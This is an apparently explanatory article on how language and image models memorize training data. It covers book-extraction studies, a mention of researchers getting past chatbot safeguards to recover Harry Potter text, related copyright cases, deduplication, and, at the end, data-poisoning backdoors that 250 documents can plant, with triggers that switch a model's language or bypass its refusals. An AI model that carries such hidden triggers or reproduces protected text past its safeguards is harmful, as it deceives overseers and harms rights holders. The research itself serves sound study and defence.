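Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. Their product is the elicitation probability of the suffix. Researchers can compute it exactly, without sampling, by running the model once over the passage.

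A product of 50 probabilities is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce the whole suffix with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. For p to reach 50%, that mean has to be 98.6%.

The researchers examine a whole book by testing a 100-token window, moving it forward ten characters, and repeating until the end. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows. Extraction coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches the chosen threshold.

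### All of *1984* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized all of *1984* except for an editor's foreword and an appendix in the Books3 copy. At a threshold of 25%, where an attacker would need about four attempts per passage, it had still memorized 54% of the book. The model had also memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at the 0.1% threshold. It had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey that was in the same training data.

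| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

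An average of 0.6% is compatible with very different patterns of memorization. If every book had an equal share, a novel of 100,000 tokens would contain about 600 extractable tokens, or a page or two. But if the 200,000 books are equally long, the same average could come from 1,200 complete books and nothing from the other 198,800. A model of this size may have room for about a million novels, so its capacity doesn't rule this out.

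The average limits how many books the model can have memorized almost whole. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.006 / 0.9 of the books, or about 1,333, can have 90% or more of their passages in extractable form. So the model can't have memorized most of Books3, but it could still have memorized more than a thousand books almost whole.

These counts are rough because coverage is a looser measure than the extraction rate. A 50-token suffix is about 200 characters long, so around 20 overlapping suffixes include any given character, and the character counts as covered if any one of them is extractable. Average coverage across Books3 is therefore probably higher than 0.6%.

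The actual distribution lies between the two extremes. With Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but many had more than 10%, and a few had close to 100%.

### Checking that the model isn't guessing

A fluent model might produce the next 50 tokens of a novel by predicting them well, without having stored them. Cooper and colleagues tested this possibility with two negative controls, experiments in which a sound method should detect no memorization.

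In the first, they tested books from Books3 on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they found extractable text in only four small areas. These contained famous quotations that Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 Democratic convention speech.

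The second control used four books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one of these novels, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. False positives are therefore very unlikely to explain the result for *1984*, and the threshold probably misses a good deal of memorized text.

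To find out how much it misses, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, matched four books from Books3 with recent books by the same authors. They removed old quotations from each new book and used the probability of the most likely remaining passage as the threshold for the old book. The thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of Coates's book, just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%). Only one window from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold.

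Each of these thresholds is based on a single comparison book, which is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate. But the results for the first three books do not depend much on the exact thresholds. When the researchers raised each threshold a hundred-thousandfold, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* fell only from 68.5% to 55.6%.

The length of the suffix matters much more. In the same paper, another model, OLMo 2 32B, completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data when the suffix was only 10 tokens long. It also completed 1.84% of comparable passages written after its training, so a study that tested only training text would have overstated memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones.

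This bears on Morris and colleagues' conclusion that all successful extraction from large deduplicated datasets is generalization. The 2026 paper objects that the "unseen" texts in their study may have included near-copies of training texts, and that a negative result with one procedure doesn't show what another would find. Neither objection proves that the small models in that study had memorized anything, but the comparison with matched books does show that a larger model has memorized long stretches of particular novels.

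### Other books, models and prompts

Only half of the 200 books were a random sample. Cooper and colleagues chose the other hundred by hand, including works by authors who had sued Meta and some very popular titles that they expected models to have memorized. The share of heavily memorized books among the 200 therefore isn't a reliable estimate of their share of Books3.

The random hundred still included at least one heavily memorized book, Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, with coverage of 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B. This gives a lower bound on the number of such books. If a share q of Books3 were memorized at least that heavily, a random hundred would include one or more of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>100</sup>. This probability is 5% when q is about 0.05%, so with 95% confidence at least 0.05% of Books3, or about 100 books, have coverage as high as *The Alchemist*, and the true number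 could be far larger.

Coverage also depends heavily on the model. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models generally memorized more, and within the Llama family newer versions memorized more than older ones of similar size. But this doesn't hold for every book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B had higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did, although both figures are tiny.

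The models tend to memorize the same passages. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions, which contain famous lines that appear all over the internet. Repetition is a likely cause of much of the memorization in popular books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that three models from different companies memorized the same regions of the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90.

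How much of a book can be extracted also depends on how much text the researcher supplies. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For several books, however, the gains from longer prefixes leveled off well short of the whole text.

A test that requires an exact match can also miss memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had zero probability of producing a passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five token edits. Low coverage on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book. Even so, the same study found only slight memorization of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* in most of the models it tested.

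### Recovering a whole book

Coverage of nearly 100% does not mean that anyone can read the book by asking for it. The sliding window supplies the correct prefix every time, so someone rebuilding a novel this way would already need at least half of it. At a probability of 0.1%, each missing piece would also take about a thousand attempts, and the person would have no way to tell which one was correct.

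Cooper and colleagues tried to get Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the beginning of its first sentence. The only other text they supplied was the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It makes no random choices, so it gives the same result every time. The output matched the 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, not representative of most books they tested.

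Chatbots that companies sell to the public have safeguards against such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that closely matched the original. In the best run for each chatbot, they recovered these shares of the same *Harry Potter* book:

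| Chatbot | Share recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these figures, because the settings differed between chatbots. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, producing more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. All four chatbots failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, and on the negative control, a novel published after their training.

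A low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the chatbot refused to continue. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words.

The thresholds in the 2026 matched-book study have the opposite problem, since some text counts as memorized under them even though no user will ever see it. If a model produces a passage with probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of getting it. At p = 10<sup>−21</sup>, those 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for memorized text that a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage,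 the exact-match figure for *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%.

### Averages in copyright suits

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse the makers of generative AI of copyright infringement. The defendants point to low extraction rates and call memorization a rare bug in systems that otherwise store only statistical patterns. Plaintiffs cite research in which models reproduced some training data, and infer that the models contain copies of everything they trained on, including the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues point out that both sides draw conclusions about particular works from evidence about training data in general.

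Copyright protects particular works, so a court generally has to decide whether someone copied a substantial amount of protected expression from a specific one. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work infringed. An extraction rate of 0.6% across Books3 is therefore no defense to a claim over *1984*, and the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* doesn't help Kadrey prove that a model contains *Sandman Slim*.

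This creates a difficulty for class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with the same legal and factual questions. If the question is whether a model memorized a book, the answer differs from book to book, even among books by one author. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for such claims. (Lemley, one of the paper's lead authors, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including Meta.)

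Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Meta relied on fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the model most prone to copying, but only in 60% of tests. The court found that nobody could use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way, and it ruled for Meta on the training claim.

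The 60% figure is an average over tests, and without a breakdown it doesn't show whether a few books accounted for most of the successes. Cooper and colleagues found little memorization of most works by the plaintiffs. One exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Coates, and longer prefixes revealed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of it. This doesn't refute the court's finding, because Cooper and colleagues tested a version of the model without the extra training that Meta uses to prevent copying, and they extracted the book in 50-token pieces. But it suggests that a separate finding for each book would have been more informative.

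The court thought the plaintiffs might have won with a different argument, that AI models will flood the market with competing books. That argument concerns total output and total sales, so it hardly matters how much of any one novel a model memorized. But the plaintiffs presented no evidence for it, and the ruling applies only to those thirteen authors.

A German court took up a question that the American one left open, whether a model's parameters can be a copy. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The Decoder reports that OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific training data. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA. It compared the lyrics with the output of two ChatGPT models and, according to PwC's *LG München*, rejected chance as an explanation because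 the lyrics were too long and complex. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the lyrics could be obtained without deceptive prompts.

OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, and the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026. That day, the lower court also ruled largely for GEMA in a case against the music generator Suno over six songs, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

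EU law allows exceptions for the incidental inclusion of a work in other material, and a guest post titled *Lost in (incidental) memorization* suggests that memorization could qualify if it is unintentional and rare. The Munich court rejected the incidental-inclusion defense on other grounds, but it could be raised again on appeal. If the appeal court accepts it, much will depend on whether "rare" refers to the whole training set or to the song in question, because a model can memorize little on average across billions of documents and still memorize nine lyrics completely.

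In New York, where news organizations and authors are suing OpenAI, the dispute is partly about which average to use. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. OpenAI's figure, about 1.2 reproductions per million chats, is useful evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied text, and so of how many sales a publisher might lose this way. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model contains a particular article, because most users never ask for one.

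The rate may also depend on when the chats took place. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. A low rate with the filter in place would be poor evidence of what the model produced without it.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that the court should use the models' outputs under realistic conditions to judge how far OpenAI transformed the works, which favors evidence from ordinary use. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract, a test that applies to each work separately.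 For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the relevant figure would then be closer to 12.3% than to 68.5%, and perhaps lower, since few judges would call 100,000 attempts at one passage straightforward.

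## Repeated and unusual training examples

Training examples that appear many times in the data, or that resemble nothing else in it, take up far more than an equal share of a model's memory. Some of the best evidence on repeated examples comes from image generators. In 2023, a copyright suit against the makers of one generator led many people to calculate how much the model could store per image.

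### Less than one byte per image

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. Its training data came from a collection of more than five billion captioned images, but the model takes up only about four gigabytes. Soon afterward, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that each image could have contributed only a tiny amount of information.

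This became a legal argument in January 2023, when three artists filed a proposed class action against Stability AI and two other companies. According to Understanding AI's *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, the artists called Stable Diffusion a "complex collage tool" containing "compressed copies" of its training images. Three days later, according to Product Hunt's *Stable Diffusion Frivolous* (2023), a website of the same name launched with an annotated rebuttal. Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) attributes the site to tech enthusiasts. A blog post, *the AI art debate* (kylrth, 2023), quotes the site's estimate that image generators use "on the order of a byte or so per image".

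Kit Walsh made a more careful version of this argument in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* (2023), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The model's four gigabytes divided by more than five billion training images is less than one byte per image, and even a tiny image file has thousands of bytes. Walsh concluded that the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images, but explicitly left open whether it stores a copy of any.

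The conclusion about the total is right, even with a later study's lower figure of 160 million training images, which raises the average to 25 bytes per image. But if a compressed image takes 50,000 bytes, four gigabytes can hold 80,000 complete images, so the average cannot show that any particular image is missing. According to the blog post, images also share a lot of structure. A model needs to store that structure only once, so each image may take fewer bytes than its file size suggests. The post's other objection is that nobody had a way to measure how many bytes the model uses for each image.

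### 109 near-copies from Stable Diffusion

In the same month as the lawsuit, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion had memorized some of its training images. They looked for duplicated images first because earlier work had found these far more likely to be memorized. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, and treated images with similar lists as near-duplicates.

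They then took the 350,000 most duplicated images and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Every attempt starts from different random noise, so the 500 results should differ. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers suspected the model was reproducing a training image. A numerical comparison with the training data confirmed 94 near-copies, and checking the top thousand candidates by eye brought the total to 109. (The paper also says this check added 13, which would make 107.) Most of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

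The researchers tried captions for 350,000 of the 160 million training images and recovered 109 images, or about 1 in 3,200 of those they tried. For a caption that worked, at least ten of the 500 generated images were nearly identical, so the chance of reproducing the training image from that caption was probably 2% or more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cited this research as showing that the chance of reproducing a training image, even with a prompt designed to do so, is "literally less than one in a million", but that figure is roughly the share of all 160 million training images that the researchers recovered.

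The Foundation also inferred that at most a handful of rights holders could have a claim. The study cannot support so low a limit because it tested only about 0.2% of the training images, although these were the ones most likely to be memorized. Eric Wallace, who co-wrote the paper, told Understanding AI that a model of a few gigabytes has no room for the whole training set in compressed form, or even for a large number of the images. The study's findings are consistent with this, since 109 images at 50,000 bytes each would fill only 0.14% of four gigabytes.

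Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Even 100 copies are less than a millionth of 160 million images, so a developer could easily overlook them. But duplication alone was not enough, because the attack failed on more than 99.9% of the heavily duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen, a larger Google model.

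### From copies to output

Researchers had already measured the effect of duplicated text on models that are small by today's standards. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. About 3% of the documents were near-duplicates of others, even though C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. The sizes of the near-duplicate groups were heavy-tailed. About 1.8 million groups contained only two documents, while the largest contained 250,933. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

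Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for one pass over C4 and had it write 100,000 passages without a prompt. About 1.9% of its tokens belonged to stretches of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. For models trained on deduplicated versions of C4, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.19%.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often a model generates a sequence depending on how many copies are in its training data. On average, a sequence with ten copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If output frequency were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared ten times as often. Over this range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies.

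Suppose a dataset contains a million sequences that appear once, a thousand that appear ten times and ten that appear a hundred times. Suppose also that the cube relation continues up to a hundred copies, which is an extrapolation.

| Copies of each sequence | Number of different sequences | Share of the dataset | Relative output per sequence | Share of all copied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 98.9% | 1 | 8.3% |
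| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 83.3% |

Ten sequences out of about a million account for five-sixths of the copied text. The average is 12 units of copied text per sequence, but almost every sequence accounts for 1 unit and ten account for a million each. If the developer keeps only one copy of each sequence, the total falls by a factor of 12, but the million sequences that appeared once are just as likely to leak as before.

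The actual effect of deduplication is similar in size. Kandpal and colleagues found 1,427,212 different 400-character training sequences in a million samples from a model trained on C4. A model trained on deduplicated C4 produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Both models rarely reproduced text that appeared only once, which fits what Morris and colleagues found with deduplicated web text. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recognize copied sequences in a model's output. For sequences with a single copy, the AUC was close to chance, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack identified about 10% of them, a hundred times as many as guessing would.

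### What a random sample misses

Heavily repeated text makes up so little of a dataset that a random sample may contain almost none of it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore used two samples to test the GPT-Neo models, which had up to 6 billion parameters. They drew the first at random from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte dataset the models were trained on. For the second, they sorted sequences by number of copies and took 1,000 from each narrow range, so that sequences with 800 copies were as well represented as sequences with eight.

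"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" estimates from a random sample that the largest model it tested could reproduce at least 1% of its training data, the Pile. Among sequences that appeared 100 times, a model less than half as large as that one reproduced 53.6% when given 150 tokens of context. Someone who knew only the 1% figure would greatly underestimate the risk that a model will reproduce a text with 100 copies in its training data.

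A tenfold increase in parameters also raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points on the sample balanced by number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. To check whether the models were guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the successes came from memorization.

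The number of copies is an imperfect guide to whether a sequence will be memorized. In T5, a family of models trained to fill gaps in text, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were memorized more often than sequences with 159 to 196. Most of the sequences in the less-copied group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

### Text inserted a known number of times

Popular texts differ from other texts in more than how often they are repeated, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate in natural data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this problem by inserting texts into the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each book passage, biography or test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed existing documents that matched the inserted texts. Together,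 the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

The table below gives the AUC of a simple loss-based membership inference attack against the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | All copy counts together | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
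| Biographies | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test questions | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack compares the passages at each copy count with the same set of texts that were never inserted, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each count. For book passages, the attack barely beats guessing on those inserted once and almost never fails on those inserted 64 times, but a developer who saw only the overall AUC of 0.63 would think the attack weak.

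Wei and colleagues also found that, with the number of copies fixed, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized the inserted texts less than models trained on 100 billion, which favors the averaging argument. They recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger dataset. This should work for a password that appears on one web page, but it will work less well for a popular text, because a larger crawl of the web will usually contain more copies of it.

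Timing also had a strong effect. The final model had not memorized texts that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter of training. Texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. A model can therefore memorize one text much better than another, even when the training data contains the same number of copies of each.

A book's popularity had little effect on memorization once the number of copies was fixed. The smaller model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally, and the larger one memorized only slightly more from the popular ones. This supports the view that models memorize famous books mainly because the training data contains more copies of them. Other researchers can run similar experiments on the models described in *Apertus* (2025), whose developers inserted book passages between 1 and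 128 times, along with a small amount of poisoned data.

### Copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication is effective and takes little compute. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as models trained on data with the duplicates left in. But deduplication relies on a program to identify copies, and the program can miss texts that a reader would recognize as the same.

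Lee and colleagues used two methods. One removes any stretch of 50 tokens that appears elsewhere in exactly the same form. The other looks for documents that are similar overall. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates s, the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. With the settings they chose, the chance of flagging a pair for closer comparison is

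1 − (1 − s<sup>20</sup>)<sup>450</sup>

The chance of flagging a pair is 99.5% when s is 0.8, but only 1.6% when s is 0.6. Suppose someone copies a long article and changes every tenth token. Each change alters five runs, so half of the runs in each version have no match in the other, and s is one third. The chance of flagging this pair is less than one in a million. The exact method also misses it, because no unbroken match is longer than nine tokens.

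Models can learn private facts from paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies, and attackers could still recover personal details. With many repetitions, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger model if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. However, models trained on paraphrased test questions still failed to answer the originals.

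Missed copies may also explain a result from Carlini and colleagues, who tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. Exact deduplication reduced memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original dataset, but it did not help for those that appeared more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that some near-duplicates survived, and a sequence with hundreds of copies has more chances to survive in some form. Cooper and colleagues suggest the same explanation for very popular books such as *Harry Potter*. *MemBench* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on deduplicated images, still reproduces some of them, though fewer than its predecessor.

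Training for several passes repeats every example, even if the developer has removed duplicates from the data. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate at which the model reproduced training text, regardless of how many copies of the text were in the training data.

Differential privacy doesn't remove the need for deduplication, because its guarantee covers one record at a time. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.1. For adding or removing a hundred copies of the record, the limit is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000.

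### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Even perfect deduplication leaves examples that appear once and resemble nothing else. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, argued that a learner often has to memorize such examples to be accurate. The argument has five steps:

1. Real data is long-tailed. It contains many rare kinds of example, which together make up a substantial share of the whole.
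2. Many of these kinds will therefore appear exactly once in a training set.
3. The other examples do not reveal the right answer for such a case, so a learner has to memorize it to do well on similar cases later.
4. From a single example, the learner cannot tell whether it belongs to a rare kind that will come up again or is a mistake that never will.
5. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorize both.

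Suppose a training set has a million images, and 200,000 rare kinds of image each have a frequency of one in a million. Together they make up 20% of all images. About 37% of these kinds, or 74,000, will appear exactly once in the training set, and they will account for 7.4% of the images the model sees later. A model that does not memorize single examples could get all of those wrong. Memorizing a few thousand mislabeled images as well reduces accuracy very little, although it may expose the people in those images.

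On this theory, training a model to do well on average itself encourages it to store unusual examples. The conclusion depends mainly on the first and third steps. Ignoring rare kinds would barely affect the average if they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the model could generalize from frequent kinds instead of memorizing if the two had enough in common.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers later that year. To measure how much a model's performance on a training example depends on having trained on it, they compared many models trained with the example to many trained without it. They found that memorized examples often helped models classify a few similar test images, as the theory predicts. A later study, mentioned by Kandpal and colleagues, used the same measure on language models. In that study, the texts the models memorized most were noticeably different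 from the rest of the data, but simple enough to learn from a single example.

The theory was about classifiers, which only have to store a label. A label takes a few bits, while a photograph or a page of text takes thousands. So the theory explains why a model would store something about a rare example, but not why it would store enough to reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the theory may also apply to models that generate images, but they leave the question open.

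Nasr and colleagues found that image generators can reproduce unusual training images. They measured how unusual each image was by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. They attribute the difference to Imagen's higher capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. The three Imagen images are counterexamples to the claim in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) that heavy duplication seems necessary for memorization.

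In a smaller experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained image generators on CIFAR-10, the set of 50,000 photographs that Aerni and colleagues also used. About a million generated images included near-copies of 1,280 training images. The researchers then removed 5,275 duplicates from the dataset and trained again. The same procedure still produced near-copies of 986 training images, so most of the memorization did not depend on the removed duplicates.

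They also trained a GAN, an older type of image generator that learns in a very different way, and extracted 361 images from it. The first type had memorized 1,280 images, including 244 of these 361. If every image had been equally easy to memorize, the expected overlap would have been about ten.

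## Backdoors planted with 250 documents

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. Poisoning is a realistic concern because language models learn mostly from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

Under the averaging argument, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as developers train larger models on more text. In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, the general text on which a model first trains. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length.

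The capacity argument implicitly assumes that a poisoned document loses influence in proportion to the amount of clean text in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried.

### The same number at every size

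Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup three times, training 72 models in all.

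The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty per token in bits, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

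With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the data and the number of documents that a fixed rate of 0.1% would require.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
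|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment, so two effects may have canceled out. More clean text could weaken a backdoor somewhat, while larger models learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and twice as much text kept model size fixed, but they covered only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

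A second experiment better separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a saved intermediate version and planted a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also planted the backdoor after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and four poisoned batches were enough each time.

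Adding clean text probably doesn't dilute the backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow that phrase. As with duplicated passages, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

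Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these last results:

success rate = (2/n)<sup>0.9<sup>β</sup></sup>

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which pushes the success rate toward 1. The size of the dataset matters much less. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β needed for any given success rate by about five, whereas the percentage argument predicts that it should rise a hundredfold. The fit is rough, since it puts 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could yield a different equation. But other training settings clearly mattered more than dilution did. When they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to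 90.

### Why test scores barely move

Suppose that a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one unless the trigger is present, and that the trigger occurs in a fraction q of test inputs. Score the error on each answer from 0 to 1. The two models have the same error on every input without the trigger, and on the others their errors differ by at most 1. Therefore

|mean error with the backdoor − mean error without it| ≤ q

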